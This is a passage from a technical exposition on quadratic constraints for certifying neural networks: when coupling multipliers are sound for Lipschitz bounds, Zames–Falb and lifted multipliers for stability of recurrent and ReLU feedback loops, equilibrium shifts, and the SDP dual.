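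Suppose the neurons instead apply n different slope-restricted functions. Their differences also satisfy δw = Θδv with entries in [0,1], so they lie in the set that identical ReLUs fill. Any incremental quadratic constraint that holds for identical ReLUs therefore holds for every mixture of slope-restricted functions. This means that knowing the activations are identical yields no additional incremental quadratic constraints, although all the doubly hyperdominant constraints relied on it.

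The same conclusion holds for tanh, although its differences do not fill the whole set, because a nonzero input change always changes the output and so θ_i = 0 never occurs. The slope of tanh takes every value in (0,1], so each neuron can start at a point where the slope is θ_i. If the inputs then move by εd, for a vector d and small ε, the outputs move by approximately εΘd. A quadratic form at these differences equals ε² times its value at (d, Θd), plus an error that shrinks faster than ε². If the form is non-negative for all small ε, it must therefore be non-negative at (d, Θd). The case θ_i = 0 follows by continuity.

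ReLU and tanh therefore satisfy the same incremental constraints. Neither the sign of a ReLU's output nor the odd symmetry of tanh provides an additional one. For the sigmoid, the same argument gives factors between 0 and 1/4.

M is a valid incremental multiplier if and only if M_Θ is positive semidefinite for every Θ in the box. The same condition appeared earlier for a single evaluation, where it applies to neurons known only to satisfy a sector bound, the weakest assumption considered so far.

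### Why the coupling must vanish

The counterexamples rule out particular matrices T, but the description of the differences rules out every matrix with coupling, whether positive or negative. Let δu = δv − δw, and suppose δwᵀTδu ≥ 0 for all pairs of evaluations, where T need not be symmetric.

Choose two neurons i and j and leave the inputs of all others unchanged. Let θ_i = 1 and θ_j = 0, so that neuron i passes on its whole input change and neuron j passes on none. Then δw_i = δv_i and δu_j = δv_j, while δu_i and δw_j are zero. Only one entry of T remains in the form:

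δwᵀTδu = T_ij δv_i δv_j.

The input changes δv_i and δv_j can have the same sign or opposite signs, and the form is non-negative in both cases only if T_ij = 0. This holds for every ordered pair of neurons. If only neuron i's input changes and θ_i = 1/2, the form equals T_ii δv_i²/4, so T_ii cannot be negative. T is therefore a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries, which is the multiplier of LipSDP-Neuron.

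The result also excludes the cycle terms, since T need not be symmetric. For slopes between α and β, the relevant form is (δw − αδv)ᵀT(βδv − δw). The same proof works with one neuron at slope β and the other at slope α.

One might hope to keep some coupling by abandoning the pattern in which T appears in three blocks of the multiplier. Let the upper-left block be zero and let the other blocks be arbitrary, so that the constraint reads

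2δvᵀYδw + δwᵀZδw ≥ 0.

If neuron i passes on none of its input change, δw_i stays at zero while δv_i can be any number. The left side is then a straight line in δv_i, with slope 2 Σ Y_ij δw_j over the other neurons j. A line that never becomes negative has slope zero, so Y_ij = 0 whenever i and j differ. With y_i for the diagonal entries of Y, the constraint becomes

2 Σ y_i δw_i(δv_i − δw_i) + δwᵀ(2Y + Z)δw ≥ 0.

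Setting δv = δw shows that 2Y + Z is positive semidefinite. Increasing a single δv_i while δw_i stays fixed shows that y_i is non-negative. The constraint is therefore a diagonal constraint plus a term that is non-negative for all real numbers. The solver can drop that term without changing the bound, as it can with the semidefinite part of a copositive multiplier.

Coupling can therefore improve a Lipschitz bound only if the multiplier has a nonzero upper-left block, that is, if it includes products of input changes.

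### A coupling that survives

Vahedi Noori and colleagues found such a constraint for any two neurons:

(δv_1 − δv_2)² + 2δw_1δw_2 ≥ 0.

If δv_1 and δv_2 have the same sign, so do δw_1 and δw_2, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs are opposite, δw_1δw_2 is negative but no smaller than δv_1δv_2, because neither output changes by more than its input. The left side is then at least δv_1² + δv_2².

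Weighted sums of this inequality over all pairs form a new family of incremental multipliers. The upper-left block of each multiplier is a symmetric doubly hyperdominant matrix whose rows sum to zero, and the lower-right block contains the products δw_iδw_j. The family uses the same matrices as the pair terms of DeepSDP, but in different blocks. It is valid whether or not the neurons share an activation.

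The constant 2 can be improved to 4. Incremental constraints coincide with those for sector-bounded neurons, so the inequality (v_1 − v_2)² + 4w_1w_2 ≥ 0 from the previous section also holds for δv and δw. The version with 2 is half of this stronger inequality plus half of the square (δv_1 − δv_2)², which is always nonnegative and so adds nothing to the program. A factor above 4 would be unsound, since δv = δw = (1, −1) makes the left side zero at 4 and negative for any larger factor.

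The two neurons can also have different scales. For any numbers p, q and r with p, q ≥ 0 and r² ≤ pq,

pδv_1² + qδv_2² − 2rδv_1δv_2 + 4rδw_1δw_2 ≥ 0.

Replacing δw_1δw_2 by θ_1θ_2δv_1δv_2 turns the cross term into −2r(1 − 2θ_1θ_2)δv_1δv_2. The factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the cross term never exceeds the squares in size. The condition on p, q and r is that a 2 × 2 matrix is positive semidefinite, so the solver can choose p, q and r too.

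### The complete incremental set

Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derive every incremental constraint that n ReLUs satisfy. They stack the inputs of both evaluations into one vector (v, v̂) and treat the pair as a single evaluation of 2n ReLUs. The incremental constraint becomes an ordinary constraint on this larger layer, so the orthant argument applies.

Let D_1 and D_2 be the diagonal matrices of signs for the two evaluations, and let Θ_1 and Θ_2 mark the active neurons with 1 and the others with 0. M is valid if and only if

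[D_1, −D_2; Θ_1, −Θ_2]ᵀ M [D_1, −D_2; Θ_1, −Θ_2]

is copositive for every choice of D_1 and D_2. Each evaluation has 2ⁿ sign patterns, so the theorem imposes 4ⁿ conditions on matrices of order 2n.

Most of these conditions are redundant. The construction that produced every Θ used only pairs of evaluations in which each neuron's input is positive in one and negative in the other, apart from zeros. The conditions with D_2 = −D_1 therefore imply all the rest. Swapping the two evaluations gives the same condition, so only 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct conditions remain, which for three neurons means 4 instead of 64.

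The shorter list is still sound under the usual relaxation of copositivity, because each relaxed condition implies the exact one. The certified bound cannot get worse, since the solver has fewer conditions to satisfy.

### An experiment with three neurons

Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that the diagonal constraints were already complete, then found networks for which they were not. One of them has three inputs, a layer of two ReLUs, a layer of one ReLU and two outputs. They computed upper bounds on its Lipschitz constant with three classes of incremental multipliers:

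| Multipliers | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal and the new pair family | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set, relaxed | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

They also drew 10 million random pairs of inputs, and the largest ratio of output change to input change was 1.1817. This equals the complete set's bound to the reported digits, so the diagonal bound is about 6 percent too high.

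The network is small enough to check by hand. On each linear piece, the network multiplies its input by a matrix that depends only on which neurons are active. This matrix is zero if the last neuron is inactive. Otherwise, its norm is 1.1804 with only the first neuron active, 1.1815 with only the second and 1.1817 with both. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1.1817 for any choice of biases.

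That the pair family left the bound unchanged is a result of its factor 2. The stronger, rescaled inequality does lower it. The weights from the first two neurons to the third are 1.12 and −0.63, which suggests the term

(1.12δv_1 − 0.63δv_2)² + 2.8224δw_1δw_2 ≥ 0.

With weight 0.436 on this term and diagonal weights of 3.28, 1.04 and 2.18 on the three neurons, the LipSDP condition certifies a bound of about 1.24. This closes only part of the gap, but the weights came from a hand calculation that treated the first two neurons almost symmetrically, so a solver could find a bound at least as tight.

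*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which requires diagonal multipliers with non-negative entries, describes LipSDP as the least conservative method with polynomial-time guarantees. The hand calculation is an exception, because a program with three unknowns for each pair of neurons still has polynomial size, contains LipSDP as a special case and gives a smaller Lipschitz bound than LipSDP on this network. The only network tested so far has three neurons, so it is not known whether the gain persists in larger ones.

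### Fixing one of the two inputs

Coupling from a shared activation becomes sound again if one evaluation is known. Ebihara and colleagues fix a target input x̂ and ask how far f(x) can be from f(x̂) when x is within ε of x̂. They call the largest distance between the outputs the local Lipschitz constant, although they do not divide by the input change. If this constant is at most the classifier's margin at x̂ divided by √2, no input within ε of x̂ can change the label.

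Since x̂ and f(x̂) are known numbers, the only unknown vectors are x and w. The solver looks for the smallest ℓ such that

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖² − ℓ + τ(ε² − ‖x − x̂‖²) + (constraint on v and w) ≤ 0

for all real x and w, with τ ≥ 0. The constraint concerns one evaluation, so it may contain pair terms, cycle terms and, for ReLU, products. The square root of ℓ bounds the change in output. Unlike in LipSDP, the biases stay in the program.

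For the running example, take x̂ = −1/2, where f(x̂) = 1/2. With d for the output f(x), the single-evaluation pair inequality is d(1 − d) ≥ 0, and

(d − 1/2)² + d(1 − d) = 1/4.

Setting ℓ = 1/4 and τ = 0 satisfies the condition. The output therefore never differs from 1/2 by more than 1/2, however large ε is. The global Lipschitz constant of 1 only limits the difference to ε, which is twenty times as large when ε = 10.

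The certificate holds for one target input. A robustness guarantee for 1,000 images needs 1,000 programs, whereas a global Lipschitz bound serves every image.

### Constraining both evaluations jointly

The other sound approach keeps both inputs unknown but does not reduce the problem to differences. The two evaluations together contain 2n neurons that share φ, so every constraint for a single evaluation of 2n neurons applies to them. The program then contains the biases and the unknown vectors x, x̂, w and ŵ.

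LipSDP's diagonal constraint is the special case where the pair inequality compares neuron i in the first evaluation with the same neuron in the second. The joint program can also compare neuron i with neuron j, within one evaluation or across the two.

The joint program can distinguish the two networks that LipSDP confuses. For g(x) = φ(x) − φ(x), both neurons have the same input, so the pair inequality reads −g² ≥ 0 in the first evaluation and −ĝ² ≥ 0 in the second, where ĝ = g(x̂). Giving each of them weight 2 yields

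(g − ĝ)² − 2g² − 2ĝ² = −(g + ĝ)² ≤ 0,

which proves that the Lipschitz constant is 0. For the running example f, the inputs of the two neurons differ by 1, so the same constraints read f(1 − f) ≥ 0 and lead to no such conclusion.

ReLU products help in the same way. For h(x) = φ(x) − φ(−x), no incremental multiplier can certify less than 2, because other biases make this slope possible. In a single evaluation, with s_i = w_i − v_i as before, the quantity h − x equals both s_1 − w_2 and w_1 − s_2. Multiplying the two expressions gives

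(h − x)² = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 − w_1w_2 − s_1s_2.

Complementarity makes the first two terms zero, and the products w_1w_2 and s_1s_2 are non-negative, so h must equal x. The joint program can use this identity in both evaluations to certify every Lipschitz bound above the true value 1.

### Activations with built-in coupling

For some activations, coupling terms are sound on differences because the activation itself combines its inputs. MaxMin only reorders its two inputs, so the sum of its outputs equals the sum of its inputs. The same must hold for the changes:

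δw_1 + δw_2 = δv_1 + δv_2.

The difference between the outputs is |v_1 − v_2|, and an absolute value never changes by more than its argument. This gives a second constraint with coupling terms:

(δv_1 − δv_2)² − (δw_1 − δw_2)² ≥ 0.

The starting point does not matter here because both outputs depend on one comparison. MaxMin needs only one ReLU, r = φ(v_1 − v_2), since w_1 = v_2 + r and w_2 = v_1 − r. With t = v_1 − v_2, the left side of the last constraint equals 4δr(δt − δr), four times the diagonal constraint of that ReLU. The constraint that couples the two outputs is therefore a diagonal constraint written in other variables.

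GroupSort extends MaxMin to larger groups by sorting all the inputs in a group, which also preserves their sum. By the rearrangement inequality, sorting two vectors cannot move them further apart, so ‖δw‖ ≤ ‖δv‖ within each group. In 2024, Pauli, Havens and colleagues extended LipSDP to MaxMin and GroupSort with quadratic constraints designed for these activations. The differences in separate groups are as independent as those of separate ReLUs, so coupling the two hidden ReLUs of two MaxMin pairs through a matrix T would fail for the reason given above.

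Similarly, *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* allows full multiplier matrices for average pooling but only diagonal ones for maximum pooling. An average is linear, so the change in the output depends only on the change in the inputs. The change in a maximum also depends on which input was largest at the start, and this can differ between channels.

### Contraction of recurrent networks

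The restriction to diagonal multipliers also matters when checking whether a recurrent network is contracting, meaning that any two of its trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate. Like a Lipschitz bound, contraction compares two evaluations of the network.

*Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives matrix inequalities for contraction in two kinds of recurrent network, in continuous and discrete time. It considers activations with slopes in [0,1] and in [−1,1], and uses a diagonal matrix Q of positive weights in every case. The extended version, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026), keeps Q diagonal and allows each neuron its own activation. Allowing different activations does not weaken the result, because the same input and output differences are possible whether or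 not the neurons share an activation.

Gokhale and colleagues show that their certificates are optimal when the weight matrix is symmetric. For other weight matrices, the diagonal form may exclude some networks that a richer incremental multiplier would admit. The general lemma in *Contracting Neural Networks* applies to any valid incremental multiplier, so it would apply directly to the pair inequality with products of input changes.

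## Zames–Falb multipliers for recurrent networks and feedback loops

Coupled inequalities need several points on the graph of one function. So far, these points have come from different neurons. A recurrent network provides them even if it has only one neuron, because that neuron applies the same φ at every time step. The same is true of a fixed neural controller in a feedback loop. The shared activation becomes useful again for ordinary stability, because ordinary stability concerns one trajectory at a time, whereas contraction compares two.

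### One neuron at many times

Let v(k) be the neuron's input at time k, with w(k) = φ(v(k)) and u(k) = v(k) − w(k). After T + 1 steps there are T + 1 points on one graph, and the doubly hyperdominant theorem applies to them as it does to T + 1 neurons. A stability proof has to cover unlimited time, however, and a solver cannot choose a matrix that grows with T. The remedy is to generate the matrices of all sizes from a few numbers. Choose coefficients m_i for i from −N to N, and let m_i multiply the product w(k)u(k − i) at every time k. The matrix then has m_0 along its main diagonal and a constant value along every other diagonal. It is doubly hyperdominant for every T if

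m_i ≤ 0 for i ≠ 0, and m_0 ≥ Σ |m_i| over all i ≠ 0.

A row in the middle of the matrix contains all the coefficients, so its sum is m_0 minus the total size of the others. Rows near the edges lack some of the nonpositive entries, so their sums are at least as large, and the same holds for columns. The theorem then gives

Σ_k Σ_i m_i w(k)u(k − i) ≥ 0 for every T,

where the sum leaves out products that involve a time before 0 or after T. This is the discrete-time Zames–Falb condition. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, derive it in this way.

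For example, m_0 = 1 and m_1 = −1 give the running sum of w(k)(u(k) − u(k − 1)). With φ(v) = v/2 and the inputs 2 and 1, its two terms are 1 and −0.25. The running sum is never negative, even when a single term is. If φ is odd, the side coefficients may have either sign, as long as their absolute values add up to at most m_0. For n neurons that share φ, each m_i becomes an n × n matrix that can also pair one neuron's current value with another's earlier value.

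O'Shea introduced these multipliers for continuous-time systems in 1967, and Zames and Falb formalized them in 1968, according to *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (2020). In that literature, the multiplier is a linear filter that the analyst adds to the loop only for the analysis, with its inverse next to the nonlinearity. Turner explains that the filter helps prove stability. A loop is stable if its nonlinear part is passive, which roughly means that it generates no energy, and its linear part is strictly passive. Few linear parts are strictly passive, but the linear part combined with the filter may be.

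A multiplier is causal if it pairs w(k) only with present and past values of u, which means m_i = 0 for all negative i. It is anticausal if it uses only present and future values, and acausal (or noncausal) if it uses both past and future values. An acausal multiplier does not require predicting u, because the product w(k)u(k + 1) can be computed one step later from the stored output w(k) and the current u. The program therefore only has to store old values of v and w.

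Causal and anticausal multipliers are both useful in practice, because which kind certifies the larger gain depends on the loop. Carrasco, Maya-Gonzalez and colleagues added an anticausal search in *LMI search for rational anticausal Zames–Falb multipliers* because the earlier search covered only causal multipliers. In *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers*, the causal search for odd functions certifies one test loop up to a gain of 12.44, and the anticausal search only up to 1.50. For another loop, the causal search reaches 0.9222 and the anticausal search 1.0869. The same paper proves that if any Zames–Falb multiplier proves a loop stable, one with finitely many coefficients does too. In numerical computation, adding coefficients can lower the certified gain. On the first loop, it peaks at 13.53 with 28 coefficients on each side and falls slightly, to 13.51, with 100.

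### From the inequality to a stability proof

A recurrent network without external input and a linear plant under a neural controller have the same form:

x(k + 1) = Ax(k) + Bw(k),  v(k) = Cx(k) + Dw(k),  w(k) = Φ(v(k)).

For the recurrent network, x is the hidden state. For the controlled plant, x is the plant's state and v contains the inputs of all neurons in the controller. The loop is stable if x(k) tends to zero from every starting state.

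The proof needs a function V(x) = xᵀPx, with P positive semidefinite, that plays the part of stored energy. A loop with one state shows the simplest case. Let x(k + 1) = 0.5x(k) − φ(x(k)), with φ slope-restricted on [0,1] and φ(0) = 0. With V = x² and weight 1 on the neuron's own constraint,

(0.5x − w)² − x² + w(x − w) = −0.75x².

Since w(x − w) is non-negative, each step reduces x² to at most a quarter of its value.

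With a Zames–Falb multiplier, the constraint at time k involves earlier values of v and w, so the analyst adds these to the state. Call the longer state x̂ and the time-k part of the Zames–Falb sum q(k). The solver looks for P, the coefficients m_i and some ε > 0 such that

V(x̂(k + 1)) − V(x̂(k)) + ε‖x̂(k)‖² + q(k) ≤ 0

for all real x̂ and w. This is again a linear matrix inequality. Because q(k) can be negative, V may rise at some steps. Adding the inequality from time 0 to time T gives

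V(x̂(T + 1)) + ε Σ ‖x̂(k)‖² + Σ q(k) ≤ V(x̂(0)).

The first term is non-negative because P is positive semidefinite, and the sum of the q(k) is non-negative by the Zames–Falb condition. The sum of ‖x̂(k)‖² is therefore at most V(x̂(0))/ε for every T, so x̂(k) tends to zero.

The argument requires Σ q(k) ≥ 0 for every T. Control theorists call this a hard integral quadratic constraint; a soft one holds only in the limit of infinite time. A more general theorem by Megretski and Rantzer allows soft constraints and does not require P to be semidefinite, but it proves that bounded-energy inputs produce bounded-energy outputs, not that the state tends to zero.

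### Lifting

Another way to use the repetition over time is lifting, which treats N time steps as one large step. Substituting the first equation of the loop into itself gives x after N steps in terms of the starting x and the N intermediate values of w. For a network of n neurons, stacking these values gives a vector with nN components, all produced by the same φ. Any static multiplier for nN neurons then applies, and V only has to fall once every N steps. In the version that Vahedi Noori and colleagues used in 2024, x keeps its original length, whereas the liftings of Lee and Seiler and of *Absolute Stability via Lifting and Interpolation* lengthen it as N grows.

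The entries of a lifted multiplier can vary along the diagonals, unlike a filter's, which gives it some extra flexibility. But it cannot couple the last step of one block with the first step of the next, whereas a filter couples every step with its neighbours.

### The margins of a benchmark loop

Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared two classes of multipliers on a loop with a single activation and an adjustable gain α ≥ 0:

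v(k + 1) = 0.5v(k) − α(2w(k) + 0.92w(k − 1)).

One class consisted of the doubly hyperdominant multipliers. The other added the constraints specific to ReLU, namely the products and the free diagonal weights. For each class, a bisection search gave the largest α at which the lifted program could still prove stability.

| Steps N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest α, doubly hyperdominant | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.8636 | 0.8820 | 0.8911 |
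| Largest α, ReLU constraints | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 4.2999 | 33.472 | 181.543 |
| Time, doubly hyperdominant (s) | 3.80 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.33 |
| Time, ReLU constraints (s) | 4.73 | 4.87 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.32 |

With N = 1, both classes reduce to the classical circle criterion, for which the published margin is 0.6510. The small difference is within the bisection tolerance. The two rows diverge for larger N because the lower row holds only for ReLU, while the upper row holds for every slope-restricted φ with φ(0) = 0 and is therefore limited by the worst function in that class.

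For comparison, Vahedi Noori and colleagues quote a margin of 1.0870 for Zames–Falb filters and describe it as the largest possible for all functions with slopes in [0,1], since the loop is unstable at that gain when φ(v) = v. But this margin covers only odd functions. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* lists two values for the same loop, 1.0869 for odd functions and 0.9115 for slope-restricted functions in general. A one-sided saturation confirms that the larger value cannot hold for the whole class. Take φ(v) = min(v, 1), which has slopes in [0,1] and vanishes at 0 but is not odd. At α = 1, the input v repeats the cycle

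1.970, 0.444, −1.585

forever, so the loop is not stable, although 1 is below 1.0870. The reader can check a step with the loop equation. From 1.970, where w = 1, with −1.585 as the previous output, the next input is 0.985 − 2 + 1.459 = 0.444.

The same function also shows that 0.9115 cannot be improved. Solving for the cycle at other gains shows that it first appears at α = 0.91146, which rounds to the Zames–Falb margin. Zames–Falb filters with only two coefficients on each side therefore give the exact margin for the class on this loop. The lifted multipliers with N = 12 give a slightly lower margin of 0.8911. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* addresses how to find destabilizing functions like this one.

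Zames–Falb multipliers do not always give an exact stability test. Kharitenko's loop remains stable at gains well beyond those that any Zames–Falb multiplier can certify. It is a counterexample to a conjecture, repeated in *Convex searches*, that whenever the multipliers fail at a gain for which the linear loop is stable, some slope-restricted function destabilizes the loop.

For ReLU, the true margin of the benchmark loop is infinite. If v(k) ≤ 0, then w(k) = 0 and v(k + 1) is half of v(k) minus a non-negative amount, so it is also nonpositive. From then on the neuron stays inactive, and after one more step v halves each time. If v(k) is positive, v(k + 1) is at most half of it. In both cases v tends to zero, whatever the value of α. The ReLU margin can exceed 1.0870 because neither of the two functions that destabilize the loop, φ(v) = v and φ(v) = min(v, 1), is a ReLU. Vahedi Noori and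 colleagues checked their result by simulating the ReLU loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and every run converged to zero. Their bisection started with an upper limit of 200, so it could not have returned a larger margin for any N.

### Bounding the gain of a recurrent network

The two classes differ less when a finite bound on the network's gain exists. In a second experiment, Vahedi Noori and colleagues bounded the gain from disturbance to output of a recurrent network with four states, two ReLUs, three disturbance inputs and three outputs.

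| Steps N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, doubly hyperdominant | 34.379 | 13.450 | 7.992 | 5.844 | 4.811 | 4.263 |
| Bound, ReLU constraints | 7.556 | 5.530 | 3.932 | 3.466 | 3.247 | 3.128 |

The bound without ReLU-specific constraints is about 4.5 times the bound with them at one time step, and about 1.4 times at six. More time steps can therefore make up for much of the missing information about the activation in this example. No number of steps could do so for the benchmark loop, because that loop is unstable with the other functions in the class. Both bounds are still falling at N = 6, so the true gain may be well below 3.128. Each bound took at most 1.25 seconds to compute.

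The notation sections of the 2024 and 2025 papers misprint the definition of doubly hyperdominant matrices, giving the off-diagonal entries as non-negative. The lemmas use the correct sign, which is non-positive. A program that followed the misprinted definition would be unsound.

### Filters made for ReLU

Lifting applies the ReLU products within a block of time steps. Vahedi Noori and colleagues (2025) use the same products to build a filter for a single ReLU. With s = w − v as before, the filter adds up the products w(k)w(k − i), s(k)s(k − i) and w(k)s(k − i), with coefficients that depend only on the delay i. The coefficients must be non-negative, except that the one on w(k)s(k) may have either sign, as in the static case. Each term is non-negative, so the running sum is non-negative at every time and the stability proof above applies unchanged. The new class contains all Zames–Falb filters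 for slopes in [0,1], for the same reason that the static products contain the doubly hyperdominant multipliers.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues report that these filters give larger stability margins than Zames–Falb filters and than their own lifted multipliers, sometimes by a large factor. They leave filters for several ReLUs to future work, along with the question of whether the complete set of static constraints for ReLU can also be turned into a filter. Kharitenko cites another work, *Dynamic Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, which appears from its title to address several ReLUs.

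In continuous time, Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023) had already derived quadratic constraints for ReLU and used them to strengthen two classical stability tests, the circle criterion and the Popov criterion. The circle criterion uses a quadratic V, to which the Popov criterion adds the integral of the activation. Vahedi Noori and colleagues credit this work as a starting point for their discrete-time constraints.

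### The six-neuron network

The recurrent network of Ebihara and colleagues has the update x(k + 1) = WΦ(x(k)), apart from external inputs, where W depends on the two adjustable weights a and b introduced earlier. They asked for which (a, b) bounded-energy inputs always produce bounded-energy responses. A simple argument shows that this holds at a = b = 0. The matrix W has norm 0.9605 there and ReLU never lengthens a vector, so signals shrink on every pass through the loop.

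They then compared four tests, varying a between −2 and 2 and b between −10 and 10. The first was this small-gain argument with an adjustable scale for each neuron. The second added only constraints on the signs of the outputs. The third instead used doubly hyperdominant and full-block multipliers, and the fourth combined everything with copositive multipliers in both w and s.

The third test succeeded on a much larger region than the second, although it failed at the point (1.0, 1.4) mentioned earlier. The paper plots the regions but does not measure them, so readers can judge only by eye how much the fourth test adds. All four tests use a single time step. Ebihara and colleagues expected lifting to extend their method the way filters extend static Zames–Falb multipliers, and the later experiments with lifted ReLU constraints support this.

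### Neural controllers

A controller usually keeps a plant stable only from some starting states, so *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* looks for a large ellipsoid of states from which the plant returns to its equilibrium. Within the ellipsoid, each neuron's input stays in a bounded interval. The method fixes an interval for each first-layer neuron, propagates the intervals through the later layers, and computes slope bounds that are valid on each interval. These local bounds can be much tighter than [0,1], but using them means the stability condition must also ensure that the state never leaves the ellipsoid.

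The method in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* uses acausal Zames–Falb filters and full-block multipliers. The full-block multipliers can use the slope bounds as well as the sector bounds, because the change in a neuron's output between two successive steps equals the change in its input times a factor within the slope bounds. An earlier method by Yin, Seiler and Arcak used only static multipliers and filters with a delay of one step, which are special cases of the newer method's multipliers and filters. The paper reports improvements over such earlier approaches in its examples.

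### The equilibrium trap

The stability proofs above assume that the equilibrium is at zero and that φ(0) = 0 for every neuron. A trained network has biases, and a controller may have to hold its plant at a nonzero state, so the neurons' inputs v* at the equilibrium are generally not zero. The usual remedy is to measure everything from the equilibrium. Neuron i then has the shifted activation

φ̃_i(t) = φ(v*_i + t) − φ(v*_i).

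These are the same shifted functions that made coupling unsound in Lipschitz bounds, but here the second evaluation is at the equilibrium. The diagonal constraint remains valid, but the coupled constraints can fail when the nonlinearity's graph has different shapes around the different inputs v*_i.

Take two tanh neurons with v* = (0, 1). The slope of tanh is 1 at 0 and 0.42 at 1. If both inputs increase by a small amount t, the outputs increase by about t and 0.42t, and the changes of u are about 0 and 0.58t. The pair expression is then

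(t − 0.42t)(0 − 0.58t) = −0.34t²,

but the pair inequality requires it to be non-negative.

The error can certify an unstable loop. Consider a plant with one state and a controller with these two neurons:

x(k + 1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k),  d = tanh(x) − tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1).

The equilibrium is x = 0. Both neurons see the same deviation x, so the pair constraint reads −d² ≥ 0. With V = x² and weight 2 on this constraint, the stability condition becomes

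(0.5x + d)² − x² − 2d² = −(d − x/2)² − x²/2.

This is never positive, so the solver incorrectly classifies the equilibrium as stable. Near zero, d is about 0.58x and each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.08, so a state that starts slightly above zero moves away and settles near 1.28.

Keeping the original coordinates, as the output bounds did, avoids the false certificate but does not recover the coupling. The pair inequality is valid in those coordinates, and its left side is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18 at the equilibrium of this example. The stability condition must also hold there, where V does not change and no other valid constraint can contribute a negative amount. A positive weight on the pair would make the total positive, so the solver has to set the weight to zero. A constraint can therefore help to prove stability only if it holds with equality at the equilibrium.

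Some neurons can still share a nonlinearity after the shift. *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* points out that if the equilibrium is at zero and the network has no biases, no shift is needed and all neurons still share φ. The two recurrent networks and the benchmark loop above meet this condition. More generally, neurons with equal equilibrium inputs can be soundly coupled, because their shifted activations are the same function. For ReLUs, constraints on products that vanish at the equilibrium also remain valid. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 are inactive at the equilibrium, their outputs there are zero, so w_1w_2 ≥ 0 also holds for the deviations.

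A neuron's values at different times can always be coupled, because its shifted activation depends on v*_i, which is constant over time, so these values still lie on one graph. *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* therefore uses full coefficient matrices when the shifted activation is repeated across neurons. Otherwise it uses diagonal matrices, which connect each neuron only with its own past and future.

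Local slope bounds require similar care, even in a network without biases. The constraint for slopes between μ and ν compares the values of w − μv and νv − w across neurons, which is justified only if all the coupled neurons share the same μ and ν. Suppose one tanh neuron stays within [−0.5, 0.5], where its slope is at least 0.786, and another within [−2, 2], where its slope is at least 0.071. With ν = 1 for both, inputs of 0.5 to the first and 0.4 to the second give (0.069 − 0.352)(0.038 − 0.020), which is negative. The formula in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* has a separate slope interval for each neuron, so an analyst using full coefficient matrices must enter the same interval for all the coupled neurons, wide enough to cover each one's slopes. With diagonal matrices, each neuron can keep its own interval.

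## How much coupling tightens output bounds of feedforward networks

For a single evaluation of a feedforward network, coupling can close anywhere from none to all of the gap between the diagonal bound and the true maximum. The dual of the semidefinite program explains this range and provides a test that can prove a computed bound is exact.

### The dual problem as a table of averages

While searching for the weights used in the proofs so far, most solvers also work on a second problem, the dual, whose unknown is a positive semidefinite matrix H. Its rows and columns correspond to the entries of (1, x, w), its top-left entry is 1, and each other entry stands for a product such as x_1w_2 or w_1w_2. The entries of every such matrix are the averages of these products over some finite collection of points (x, w), which need not be evaluations of the network. Solving the dual means finding the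 collection with the largest average output. Apart from degenerate cases, this largest average equals the smallest bound that the weights can certify. The averaging test in the earlier sections used this fact with collections found by hand.

Each weight in the proof corresponds to one constraint on the averages. With s = w − v as before, the constraints for ReLU are:

| Weight in the proof | Constraint on the collection |
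|---|---|
| Non-negative, on an input inequality g(x) ≥ 0 | The average of g(x) is non-negative |
| Non-negative, on w_i ≥ 0 or s_i ≥ 0 | The average of w_i or s_i is non-negative |
| Either sign, on w_i s_i = 0 | The average of w_i s_i is zero |
| Non-negative, on w_i w_j, s_i s_j or w_i s_j | The average of that product is non-negative |
| Non-negative, on a DeepSDP pair term | The average of w_i s_j + w_j s_i is non-negative, given zero averages for w_i s_i and w_j s_j |

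The last two rows are the coupling terms. Each added constraint removes some collections. For φ(−φ(x)), the product w_1w_2 removed the two-point collection with average output R/2, and the bound fell from R/2 to zero. If the best collection already satisfies the new constraint, the bound does not change.

With all the product constraints in place, the table of averages for (1, s, w) is doubly non-negative, meaning that it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to compare existing relaxations. It lists DeepSDP's coupling as two separate conditions, w_i s_j ≥ 0 and w_j s_i ≥ 0, which slightly overstates the coupling's strength because the pair term constrains only the sum of the two products.

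### When the averages give the exact answer

A collection can have non-negative averages even if some of its points have negative entries. If we require w and s to be non-negative at every point, the table of averages is completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices aaᵀ with non-negative vectors a. In the proof, this requirement corresponds to allowing every copositive multiplier instead of only those with non-negative entries.

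The stronger requirement makes complementarity hold at every point, since an average of non-negative numbers w_i s_i is zero only if each of them is zero. Every point is then a true evaluation of the ReLUs. If every point's input also lies in X, no output in the collection exceeds the true maximum, so neither does their average, and the bound is exact.

The condition on the inputs needs separate attention. Take the single neuron

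f(x) = φ(x − 0.9) on [−1, 1],

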